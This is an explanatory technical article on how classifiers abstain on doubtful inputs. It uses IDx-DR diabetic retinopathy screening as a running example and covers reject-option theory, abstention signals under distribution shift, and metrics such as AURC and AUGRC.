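# When AI systems refuse doubtful inputs: quality, confidence and error-predicting signals under distribution shift

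## What does it mean for an AI system to abstain?

An AI system abstains when it withholds its answer on an input because an error seems too likely. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision in which a machine could either name a character or reject it, and put separate weights on errors, rejections and correct readings. Researchers have since studied this under the names "reject option" and "selective classification". In most designs the software computes a number, called the signal, for each input and compares it with a threshold. The signal may rate the input itself, as a sharpness score does for a photograph, or it may come from the model's answer, as a probability does. Engineers usually pick the threshold on data from one source, such as a single clinic's camera, and then run the system on inputs from elsewhere.

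One example is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018 to screen for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. The system examines photographs of the back of the eye and returns a result without a clinician reading them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes two algorithms in the system. One makes the diagnosis, and the other checks whether the four photographs, two per eye, show the right area of the retina and have good enough focus, colour balance and exposure.

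If one of the four photographs is blurred, the system can refuse and leave the patient without a result, ask for a new photograph, or refer the patient to a person, here an eye-care provider.

Under the trial's protocol, staff first responded to unusable photographs by taking new ones. They got a usable set at the first attempt from 64.7% of participants, and the others needed between one and five retries. When an operator could not capture three good images through an undilated pupil, the system recommended dilating drops, which 23.6% of participants needed. There were still 33 participants, of the 852 with a reference grading, who had only an "insufficient quality" output. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' web page *IDx-DR*, clinics should retest patients without a result at once or refer them. This instruction matters because ten of those 33 had more than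 mild retinopathy according to the reference graders, and would have gone home undiagnosed if the system had only refused. That 30% rate is close to the 24% among participants who did get a result.

The number of patients who get a result also depends on what happens after a failed check. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, ran the product at a German diabetes hospital under a protocol that allowed no dilating drops or retakes after the system rejected a set of images. Of 875 patients, 555 (63.4%) received a grade. The system rejected the images of 228, and staff could not obtain images from another 92. In the 2018 trial, 96.1% of participants with a reference grading received a result. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the German patients were inpatients and staff photographed some of them with a different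 camera. Still, the German figure is close to the trial's first-attempt rate, which suggests that retakes and drops account for much of the difference.

Passing a case to a person differs from refusing it. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes passing a case on as a routing or escalation decision, and a separate line of research, "learning to defer", includes the person in the decision rule. In the version that *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) traces to Madras and colleagues in 2018, the system compares the model's confidence with the human's and hands over the cases on which the human is more likely to be right. How much this helps depends on what the person receives. Ophthalmologists in the German study graded the same photographs as IDx-DR, and only 5.1% of the available images were readable to them but not to the system. Sending blurred photographs to a specialist would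 therefore have resolved few of the rejected cases. Sending the patient can help more, because the specialist can dilate the pupil and examine the eye. The Thai national programme in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* referred patients whose images were ungradable, as well as those with disease or low visual acuity.

### The predictor and its selection rule

All three responses begin with the same yes-or-no step, and most of the theory deals with that step alone. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a pair: a predictor h, which gives an answer h(x) for an input x, and a selection function g, which gives the input a score. With a threshold τ, the pair follows the rule

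answer h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ, otherwise abstain.

High scores have to mean safe inputs, so a signal that estimates the chance of an error must have its sign reversed. The rule leaves open where g comes from. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejectors that filter inputs before they reach the predictor, as the quality check in IDx-DR does, from rejectors that use the predictor's output.

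Two numbers describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the inputs that it answers. For a random input X with true label Y,

coverage = P( g(X) ≥ τ )

selective risk = P( h(X) ≠ Y | g(X) ≥ τ ).

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) defines the second quantity for any measure of loss, as the total loss on the inputs the system answered, divided by the number of inputs received and then by coverage.

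In a hypothetical example, a model gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong when it answers them all. With a threshold for abstaining, it answers only 800 of the inputs and gets 40 of those wrong.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Refused | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| All inputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 80%. Selective risk is 40/800, or 5%, half the error rate of the model without a threshold. The threshold also withholds 140 correct answers.

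The refused group shows how good the signal is. There, 60 of 200 answers (30%) would have been wrong, against 10% overall. Had the system refused 200 inputs at random, they would have included about 20 errors, and selective risk would have stayed at 10%. A perfect signal would have put all 100 errors among the 200 refusals and left none in the answers. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance from that ideal the selective classification gap, which is five percentage points in this example. Better signals can close only part of such a gap because some inputs do not fully determine their label. Two patients with identical scans may have different outcomes, for example, so even the best possible predictor will sometimes be wrong on such inputs.

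Raising the threshold τ makes the system refuse more inputs and, if the signal is useful, lowers selective risk. Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk, and researchers plot these pairs as a risk-coverage curve. A selective risk reported without its coverage means little, since a system that answers only the ten easiest of 1,000 inputs may well make no errors.

### What a refusal costs

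Where to set the threshold depends on the losses assigned to errors and refusals. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimum rejection rule. Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of d. If p(x) is the probability that the answer to input x is wrong, answering has an expected loss of p(x), while refusing always has a loss of d. Refusing when p(x) > d and answering otherwise therefore minimizes the expected loss.

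With two classes and d = 0.2, the system answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and refuses in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this case to show that the rule only requires knowing which side of each threshold the probability falls on, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. With two classes, the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time, so refusing never lowers the expected loss when its penalty, d, is 0.5 or more.

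The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 inputs as a batch. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each refusal as a loss of d, answering everything gives a total loss of 100. Using the threshold gives 40 for the remaining errors plus 200d for the refusals, which is lower only if d is below 0.3, the error rate in the refused group. If a refusal is half as bad as an error, the total is 140, and the clinic would do better with no threshold.

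In practice, d depends on which of the three responses follows. A retake takes little time: a medical student in the German study needed 219 seconds on average for a full set of photographs on the first day and 137 seconds later on. A referral requires an appointment. A refusal with no follow-up can do as much harm as a missed diagnosis if the patient has the disease. It would therefore make sense to order retakes more readily than referrals, but a system with a single threshold can't do that. Giving every error the same penalty is also crude, because missing a sight-threatening disease is worse than a false alarm. Chow's 1957 formulation already allowed different weights for different types of error.

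Many users cannot quantify how bad a refusal is. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) describes two alternatives. Users can fix a minimum coverage and make selective risk as low as possible, or fix a maximum selective risk and answer as many inputs as possible. In both cases, engineers usually compute the signal for each input in a small labelled calibration set, check which answers are right, and choose the threshold τ that meets the target.

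Chow's rule is optimal when p(x) is the true probability of error, but deployed systems only have an estimate of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. These thresholds also have to be set using data from a particular distribution.

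### When the inputs change

Coverage and selective risk depend on both the system and the source of its inputs. Fisch and colleagues write both measures as functions of the input distribution, and Liang and colleagues recompute them when that distribution changes. Distribution shift, which takes several forms, is a difference between the data used to train and tune a system and the data it receives in use.

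Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a clinic's new retinal camera may produce darker photographs, but the same eye should still get the same diagnosis. The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR covers only one camera model, the Topcon NW400.

Under label shift, the classes become more or less frequent, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose a model screens for an eye disease and, among the patients it answers for, misses 20% of those with the disease and raises a false alarm for 5% of those without it. If 10% of these patients have the disease, selective risk is 6.5%. At a referral clinic where 40% of them have it, selective risk is 11%, even though the model, the threshold and the appearance of diseased eyes are the same.

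A third possibility is a class that the model has never seen. A classifier trained on ten species of bird will give an eleventh species one of the ten names. Liang and colleagues point out that a classifier always errs on such inputs, because the correct label is missing from its list, so abstaining is the only good outcome. (They call these inputs "label-shifted", a term that more often refers to changed class frequencies.) Moving a model to a new site can bring all of these changes at once, with a new camera, sicker patients and conditions that the training data lacked.

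Detecting a shift is not enough to decide whether to abstain. Fisch and colleagues note that a change in input features is neither necessary nor sufficient as a predictor of accuracy, since a model may handle the darker photographs well and fail on ones that look ordinary. Liang and colleagues similarly note that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss every error the model makes on familiar ones. The selection rule needs a signal that is low where the model makes errors, wherever the input came from.

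Suppose the invented system moves to a second clinic, where the model errs on 200 of 1,000 inputs and the old threshold again refuses 200. If 120 of the errors are among the refusals, the 800 answers contain 80 errors. Selective risk has doubled to 10%, but the signal still works, since 60% of the refused answers would have been wrong, against 20% overall. If only 40 of the errors are among the refusals, the answers contain 160 errors, selective risk is 20%, and the threshold does no better than refusing at random. In both cases, staff would see the system answer 80% of its inputs, as it did before the move. They can measure coverage by counting refusals, but somebody has to check the answers to measure selective risk and learn whether a signal tuned on one source still finds the errors on another.

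## Which signals are used to trigger abstention?

The selection rule can use signals from five families: quality scores, confidence, novelty scores, stability and error predictors. Each family requires different data and misses different errors.

These signals can be compared using a hypothetical classifier that sorts photographs of the retina into healthy, diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma. It receives a sharp, well-lit photograph from a patient with a blocked retinal vein, a disease missing from its training data. A blocked vein can make the retina bleed, as diabetes does, and the classifier labels the photograph "diabetic retinopathy". It should have abstained, because none of its three classes is correct.

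### Quality scores

"Quality" can mean a measured property of an image, a person's opinion of it, or its usefulness for a task. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), a paper by FDA staff, describes all three for medical images.

Software computes measured quality from an image's pixels, for example as brightness, sharpness or signal-to-noise ratio. Some common metrics compare a damaged image with a clean original. They suit tests of image compression but not a clinic that has only one photograph. Almost all the methods surveyed in *Face Image Quality Assessment* (Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020) work from a single image. With separate measurements of lighting or head pose, the camera operator can also see what to fix.

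Perceived quality is a human judgment. Radiologists may rate scans from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), or graders may mark each photograph as gradable or ungradable, and a model can then learn to reproduce their labels. These ratings don't require a predefined task, but raters interpret the points of a scale differently.

Task-based quality depends on how well a person or model performs with the image, so developers usually need the correct answers to train such a score. Saeed, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Image quality assessment by overlapping task-specific and task-agnostic measures*, train two networks together. One outlines tumours on prostate MRI scans, and the other, called the controller, gives each scan a score between 0 and 1. The controller's training loss multiplies the outlining error on each scan by the scan's score, so the controller can lower its loss by giving low scores to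 scans that the first network outlines badly. A minimum average score stops it from giving every scan a zero. Agreement between models can replace the correct answers, as in *ML-CLIPSim* (2026), which learns quality from how consistent the predictions of several models remain.

Errors are harder to predict in face recognition because they come from comparing two images, and the software usually scores one image without access to the other. Schlett and colleagues call this the "quality paradox".

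These kinds of quality can differ because some defects don't affect the task. For example, distortion far from the prostate may leave the tumour outline intact. Saeed and colleagues tested this on scans from 850 patients, using a second controller that ignored tumours and scored how well a network could compress and rebuild each scan. They measured the results with the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap between the predicted and true outlines. Rejecting the worst 10% of scans by the second controller's general quality score raised the Dice score from 0.354 to 0.367, a gain smaller than the spread the paper reports around either figure. Rejecting the worst 10% by task-based quality raised it to 0.415.

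The task-based score also rejected technically clean scans that were hard to read, for instance because the tumour had low contrast. A retake would not help with those, though a second radiologist might. Using both scores lets the clinic retake scans that do badly on both and send clean but difficult ones to a person, whereas a single threshold cannot separate the two groups.

An image can also look better while containing less information. Delfino and colleagues describe a study by Jensen and colleagues in which three readers looked for liver metastases on CT scans. The readers gave low-dose scans reconstructed by AI an average rating of 3.6 out of 5, against 3.4 for conventional scans at the standard dose, and the AI-reconstructed scans also had a better signal-to-noise ratio. But the readers found only 136 of 161 lesions on them, compared with 159 on the conventional scans. Either the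 lower dose or the AI reconstruction could have caused the loss, since both changed at once.

Image degradation that makes a photograph look worse to people may not make a model less accurate, and vice versa. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, degraded 5,000 photographs in 250 ways each and recorded how the answers of many image classifiers changed. Seven quality metrics designed around human vision had rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.39 with the classifiers' results, where 1 would mean the same order. A score trained on such results reached 0.70, but its correlation was only 0.54 when the task was to locate objects. A version trained for that task reached 0.81. A task-based score may therefore need retraining when the task changes.

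The photograph of the blocked vein would probably pass all three kinds of check. It is sharp and well lit, and an ophthalmologist would call it gradable. A task-based score would have been trained on the three known classes, where clear photographs usually led to correct answers.

### Confidence

Confidence comes from the model's own output, so engineers can compute it for an existing classifier without its training data. The classifier first produces a raw number, or logit, zᵢ for each class i. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

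pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Three common signals use these numbers:

top probability = maxᵢ pᵢ

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

margin = largest logit − second-largest logit.

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, so the signal is negative entropy. Suppose the photograph of the blocked vein produces logits of 6 for retinopathy, 2 for healthy and 1 for glaucoma. The top probability is 0.976, the entropy is 0.13 out of a possible 1.10 (with natural logarithms), and the margin is 4. All three indicate a confident answer. Softmax divides all the probability among the three listed classes and leaves none for "none of these".

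The choice of formula can change which inputs the system refuses. Liang and colleagues show that multiplying every logit by the same constant, which never changes an answer, can reorder the top probabilities. Take two inputs to a three-class model:

| | Gaps between the top logit and the other two | Top probability | Top probability with logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 and 10 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
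| Input B | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The system would refuse B first with the original logits but A first with doubled logits. The margin ranks B as safer in both cases, which is one reason Liang and colleagues prefer it. They also propose a version that measures distances to the classifier's decision boundaries.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, using the example of a network trained to read digits. Uncertainty about a digit that looks halfway between a 1 and a 7 is "aleatoric", because the classes overlap. Uncertainty about a picture of clothing is "epistemic", because the network hasn't learned to handle such inputs. Softmax confidence can learn to reflect the first kind, but nothing in the softmax formula makes confidence drop for inputs far from the training data.

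In practice, softmax confidence often does fall on unfamiliar images. A deep network learns features that distinguish its training classes, and unfamiliar images tend to activate those features weakly or in unusual combinations. When Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three digits, its confidence was reliably low on pictures of clothing. Softmax confidence failed mostly when the features of unfamiliar inputs overlapped with those of the training data. An image of a blocked vein could overlap in this way if the classifier's features respond to bleeding but not to the pattern that distinguishes the two diseases.

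Engineers can also train several models on the same task and measure how much they disagree. With M models, one simple measure is the variance

disagreement = (1/M) Σₘ (qₘ − q̄)²,

where qₘ is the probability that model m gives to the group's chosen answer, and q̄ is the average of these probabilities. Training M models is expensive. Monte Carlo dropout approximates the effect with one network by randomly switching off some of its units on each run. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, used 100 runs per image in their classification experiments. Disagreement is low when the models share a mistake. If five models trained on the same three classes gave the blocked vein retinopathy probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.97, the variance would be below 0.0001.

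### Novelty

A novelty score measures how far an input lies from the training data, whatever answer the model gives. Most methods compare features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the training features of each class form a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, cloud. They calculate the mean μ꜀ of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes the shape that all the clouds share. For an input x with features f(x), the signal is

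M(x) = max꜀ [ −(f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀) ].

This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The matrix Σ makes distance depend on direction. Lying 4 units from the mean adds 16 to the squared distance in a direction where the features have a variance of 1, but only 1 where the variance is 16.

Confidence is low near the boundary between two classes, while M(x) is low anywhere far from all the class means. If the blocked vein's features lie well beyond the retinopathy cloud, on the side away from the other classes, confidence will be high, but a low M(x) can still trigger abstention. If the features fall inside the cloud, the photograph will pass both checks. Earlier layers of the network may retain details that the last one discards. Lee and colleagues found that distances measured in those layers often detected unfamiliar images better, and their full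 method combines several layers.

Real features may not form Gaussian clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of each class and found that they were not normally distributed. They instead measure the distance to the k-th closest training example, after scaling every feature vector to length 1:

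z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

rₖ(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the scaled feature vector of that example. The signal is −rₖ(x). This method makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds, but the system has to store features for the training images, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs only the class means and one matrix. Someone also has to choose k. Sun and colleagues used 50 for a training set of 50,000 small images, while Liang and colleagues, who measured distances between logits, found the results very sensitive to k and settled on 2.

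Scaling also helps the Mahalanobis score. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the score on 44 models and attributed its uneven performance to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, which violate the Gaussian assumption. Scaling the vectors to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians consistently improved detection.

Engineers typically set the threshold so that about 95% of familiar inputs pass. This requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs and no record of which answers were right. But the system then refuses about 5% of familiar inputs, even if it would have answered them correctly, and answers some of the rest incorrectly.

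### Stability

Stability measures whether the model repeats its answer after a change that should not matter. For a photograph, the change might be a slight crop or a small shift in brightness. If software makes K altered copies x₁, …, x_K of an input x, a simple measure is

stability = (number of copies with h(xₖ) = h(x)) / K,

where h(x) is the model's answer. Wang and colleagues use the same comparison for a single altered image and average the result over several models.

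Language models allow other tests. Software can shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question and check whether the model still picks the same one, comparing the options' text because their letters change. Since these models usually choose their words partly at random, software can also sample several answers to one question and count how often the most common answer appears.

None of these tests requires the correct answers, but each extra copy or sample means running the model again. The changes must also leave the correct answer unchanged. Heavy blur, for example, could erase a small lesion, and the model could then reasonably change its answer to "healthy".

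A stable answer can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that their trained quality score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the consistency of the classifiers' answers but only 0.66 with their accuracy. They attribute the difference partly to classifiers getting some undamaged images wrong. The blocked vein is such a case. The bleeding remains visible in every slightly altered copy, so the classifier would probably answer "diabetic retinopathy" each time and get a perfect stability score.

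### Error predictors

An error predictor is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answer is wrong. Developers run the finished first model on labelled inputs, mark each answer as right or wrong, and train the predictor on those marks. The predictor can use the image, any of the signals above or, for a language model, that model's internal activations. If it outputs an estimated probability of error r(x), the signal is 1 − r(x).

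The labelled inputs should be separate from the first model's training data, because a network may make almost no mistakes on examples it has already learned. Even then, errors can be scarce. A classifier with 95% accuracy gives the error predictor only about 100 errors to learn from in 2,000 inputs. The predictor may learn that confident "healthy" answers on dark photographs are often wrong, which no confidence formula could reveal. But if its data include no blocked veins, it is unlikely to flag this photograph, because the classifier would mostly have been right on sharp images with visible bleeding and a top probability of 0.976.

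Developers can also train the classifier and its rejection rule together. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam in which students answer any five of ten questions, one per topic. A student who knows this in advance can study only the five easiest topics, while one who prepares for all ten has to spread the effort. Their network, SelectiveNet, has a shared body and three outputs, called heads. The prediction head gives the answer f(x), and the selection head gives a number g(x) between 0 and 1. For m training examples with labels yᵢ and a loss ℓ for each answer, these two heads minimise

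[ Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) g(xᵢ) ] / [ Σᵢ g(xᵢ) ] + λ · max(0, c − φ)²,

where φ is the average of g(xᵢ), c is the target coverage and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term is the selective risk, with each example weighted by g(xᵢ). The network can reduce it by giving difficult examples a low g, and the penalty stops it from doing so for too many. The third head answers every training example and adds an ordinary loss. Without it, the shared body would focus on the accepted examples before it had learned useful features. Developers discard this head after training.

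The penalty alone doesn't make coverage match the target exactly. With a target of 75%, SelectiveNet classified 80.2% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore set the final threshold using separate, unlabelled images. By their formula, using 1,000 such images keeps coverage within about 4.3 percentage points of the target with 95% probability, if new inputs come from the same distribution.

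At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for top probability and 1.08% for Monte Carlo dropout. But joint training also changes the classifier, so the improvement may not come from better selection. Liang and colleagues stress that a comparison of signals should keep the classifier fixed, and cite Feng and colleagues (2023), who found that trained signals did no better than simple ones. SelectiveNet also requires training a separate network for each target coverage.

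*Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) extends joint training to models that predict a number, such as a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Its model, SelPI, gives an estimate and an interval meant to contain the true age. An obvious signal for abstention is the interval's width, which is also available from conformal prediction, a method that sets intervals using held-out data. SelPI's estimate always lies inside its interval, so if the true age does too, the error can't exceed the width. But a narrow interval may miss the true age.

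Rubi and Katz measured this problem on 18 datasets with AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success; guessing would score 0.5. Interval width scored 0.72 at detecting large errors in the estimate but 0.38 at detecting intervals that missed the true value, so refusing wide intervals tended to discard those that contained the true value.

SelPI therefore has two selection heads, or gates, and answers only if both accept the input. One learns to reject intervals likely to miss the true value, and the other to reject estimates likely to be far from it. If a child's true bone age is 12 years, the first gate should reject an interval of 9 to 10. The second should reject an estimate of 8.5 with an interval of 8 to 14, even though that interval contains the true age.

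Each gate has its own target coverage. If each accepts 85% of inputs and they reject entirely different ones, the system answers only 70%. A training penalty discourages joint coverage from falling below this minimum. Rubi and Katz compared the gates with interval width on the same trained model, using a score that penalised wide intervals and intervals that missed the true value. The gates did better on all 18 datasets and closed a median of 87% of the gap between width and a perfect ranking. Their advantage disappeared on problems where the inputs almost completely determined the answer.

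## How is a signal tested against the errors it should catch?

To test a signal, researchers mark a model's answers on held-out inputs as right or wrong and sort the inputs from the highest signal to the lowest. With a useful signal, most of the wrong answers end up near the bottom of the list.

Suppose a model answers ten inputs and gets three wrong, and the errors land at ranks 4, 8 and 10. With a very high threshold, the system answers only the top input. Lowering the threshold adds one input at a time:

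| Inputs answered | Newest answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk | Errors ÷ all ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 50% | 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | right | 70% | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
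| 9 | right | 90% | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. (Face recognition researchers draw a similar plot for quality scores, the error-versus-discard curve.) In this example, the risk-coverage curve stays at zero up to 30% coverage, rises to 25% when the error at rank 4 is included, and then falls as correct answers follow. A stricter threshold therefore doesn't always make the answers safer, since reducing coverage from 50% to 40% raises the share of wrong answers from 20% to 25%.

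In the table, a clinic that tolerates a selective risk of 20% can let the system answer seven of the ten inputs. *SIEVES* (2026), a paper on scoring visual evidence, calls this share "coverage at risk" and treats it as more relevant to deployment than a summary of the whole curve, provided that the user knows the tolerable risk. On a small dataset, though, a few answers can change coverage a lot. If the clinic tolerates no errors, coverage in the example is 30%, but it would be 70% if the model had got the input at rank 4 right.

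### One number for the whole curve

Researchers comparing many signals often don't know which threshold a user will choose, so they average over all of them. The most common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. For N inputs,

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ,

where Rₖ is the error rate among the k inputs with the highest signals. In the example, the ten selective risks average 0.153. Perfect ordering, with the errors at ranks 8, 9 and 10, would give 0.065. A random order gives 0.30 on average, because the expected risk then equals the overall error rate at every coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which tests abstention in identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this random order as its baseline.

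Another measure, the error AUROC, pairs each error with each correct answer and takes the share of pairs that the signal puts in the right order. The example has 3 errors and 7 correct answers, which make 21 pairs. The error at rank 4 is above four correct answers, and the one at rank 8 is above one. The signal therefore orders 5 pairs wrongly and 16 correctly, for an error AUROC of 16/21, or about 0.76. The measure depends only on the order, so a more accurate model doesn't score higher just for making fewer errors.

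Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) propose a third measure in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They divide the number of errors among the answered inputs by the number of all inputs, answered or not, and call the result generalised risk (last column of the table). Its average over all coverage levels is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). This is the average rate of "silent" failures, meaning errors that the system passes on as answers. In the example, the AUGRC is 0.11, against 0.06 for perfect ordering and 0.165 for random ordering.

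The measures differ in how much they penalise an error near the top of the list. An error at rank r adds (1/N) Σₖ₌ᵣᴺ 1/k to the AURC and (N − r + 1)/N² to the AUGRC. With ten inputs, moving an error from rank 10 to rank 9 raises the AURC by 0.011, while moving one from rank 2 to rank 1 raises it by 0.1. The AUGRC rises by 0.01 in both cases. This can reverse a comparison, as three signals for the same ten answers show:

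| Signal | Ranks of the errors | AURC | Error AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 8, 10 | 0.153 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| B | 1, 9, 10 | 0.324 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 0.197 | 0.57 | 0.15 |

Lower is better for AURC and AUGRC, and higher is better for AUROC. Signal B scores better than signal C on AUROC and AUGRC but clearly worse on AURC, where it is also worse than a random order. Ranking one error at the top hurts signal B's AURC more than ranking the other two at the very bottom helps it.

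Traub and colleagues object to the AURC for this reason. They set out five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds. It should reflect both the model's accuracy and the signal's ranking, improve whenever either improves, and relate to ranking quality in an interpretable way. It should also work with any signal and any definition of error. In their analysis only the AUGRC meets all five. The AURC fails the second requirement, and they construct a case in which it improves although both accuracy and error AUROC get worse. The AUGRC can't do this, because for large samples it follows

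AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²,

where a is the model's accuracy. The formula also shows what the AUROC leaves out. A model with 70% accuracy and an error AUROC of 0.9 has an AUGRC of 0.066, while one with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of only 0.7 has 0.032, less than half the rate of silent failures.

Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure matters on real data by re-evaluating 13 signals on six image datasets from the FD-Shifts benchmark. Replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed which signals made the top three on five of the six datasets. The rankings under each measure were stable across 500 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the test set, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test images.

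They also examined a case on CIFAR-10 where a score learned by a method called Deep Gamblers had a worse AURC than entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, even though its accuracy and ranking were better. A few of its 446 errors had very high confidence, which caused sharp peaks at the start of the curve. Those images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the worse AURC was partly due to flaws in the dataset.

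The changed rankings show that the choice of measure matters, but not that the AUGRC is right for every user. In the table above, at 40% coverage, signal C makes no errors and signal B is wrong on 25% of its answers. At 80% coverage, C is wrong on 37.5% and B on 12.5%. A clinic that will answer only the clearest cases should therefore choose C, which has the better AURC. Traub and colleagues themselves recommend the AUGRC for comparing methods, and selective risk for a system whose threshold is already known. Any average over thresholds can mislead about a particular one. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a policy that did best at 50–70% coverage and had a good area under its curve, but was inferior at 80%.

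None of these numbers, in their usual form, reflects how serious an error is. Suppose the error at rank 4 is a missed case of sight-threatening disease and the one at rank 8 is a false alarm. If the two trade places, the curve and all three measures stay the same, though the clinic would much prefer the new order. *UtilityBench* (2026), a language-model benchmark in which some errors are more serious than others, proves that systems with equal AURC can differ in utility and that a system with a better AURC can be less useful. The AUGRC can use a weighted loss instead of an error count, but someone has to supply the weights.

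Published values also depend on how they are computed. The large-sample formula gives an AUGRC of 0.095 for the ten-input example instead of 0.11, though the difference shrinks as the test set grows. Tied scores also need a rule, for instance when a quality score has only five grades. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses the expected risk under a random order within each tied group, so that the order of the files doesn't affect the result.

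### How far a signal falls short of perfect ordering

A low AURC can come from an accurate model with a poor signal, so researchers often compare the curve with the best one possible for the same model. If the model's accuracy is a, a perfect ordering answers all the correct inputs first, and its selective risk at coverage c is

0 if c ≤ a, and 1 − a/c if c > a.

Rabanser and Papernot express this perfect-ordering bound as accuracy and measure how far a classifier's accuracy falls below it at each coverage, which they call the selective classification gap. In the ten-input example, the gap is 25 percentage points at 40% coverage and 12.5 points at 80%. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives the excess AURC (E-AURC), which is 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088 in this example.

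The perfect ordering relies on hindsight, since it places each input according to whether the answer turned out to be wrong. A signal can at best reflect the chance of an error. If every one of the ten inputs had the same 30% chance of a wrong answer, no signal could sort them better than a coin toss, and the expected gap at 70% coverage would be 30 points. Rabanser and Papernot therefore derive an upper bound that separates the possible causes:

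gap(c) ≤ label noise + model limits + ranking error + sampling error + training flaws and shift.

Label noise is the average chance, over the answered inputs, that even the best possible predictor would be wrong. Model limits cover the accuracy that the actual model loses on those inputs compared with that predictor, for example because the network is too small. Ranking error is the part that belongs to the signal:

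ranking error = (average chance of a right answer in the best possible selection) − (average chance of a right answer in the signal's selection),

where both selections contain the same share c of the inputs. It is zero in the coin-toss example, despite the large gap. Sampling error comes from testing on n inputs instead of the whole population, and has the form C√(log(1/δ)/n), where C is a constant and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Quadrupling the test set halves it. The last term combines imperfect training with the difference between the training and test distributions.

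Their experiments varied these causes one at a time. Noisier labels and smaller networks both widened the gap. Dividing all logits by a constant brought probabilities closer to observed accuracy, as measured by expected calibration error, but hardly changed the gap because it mostly kept the inputs in the same order. Averaging several independently trained networks, which reorders the inputs, reduced the gap most. The gap grew as the researchers corrupted CIFAR-10 images more strongly, and distribution shift also contributed to it when a cancer-detection model received images from a new hospital.

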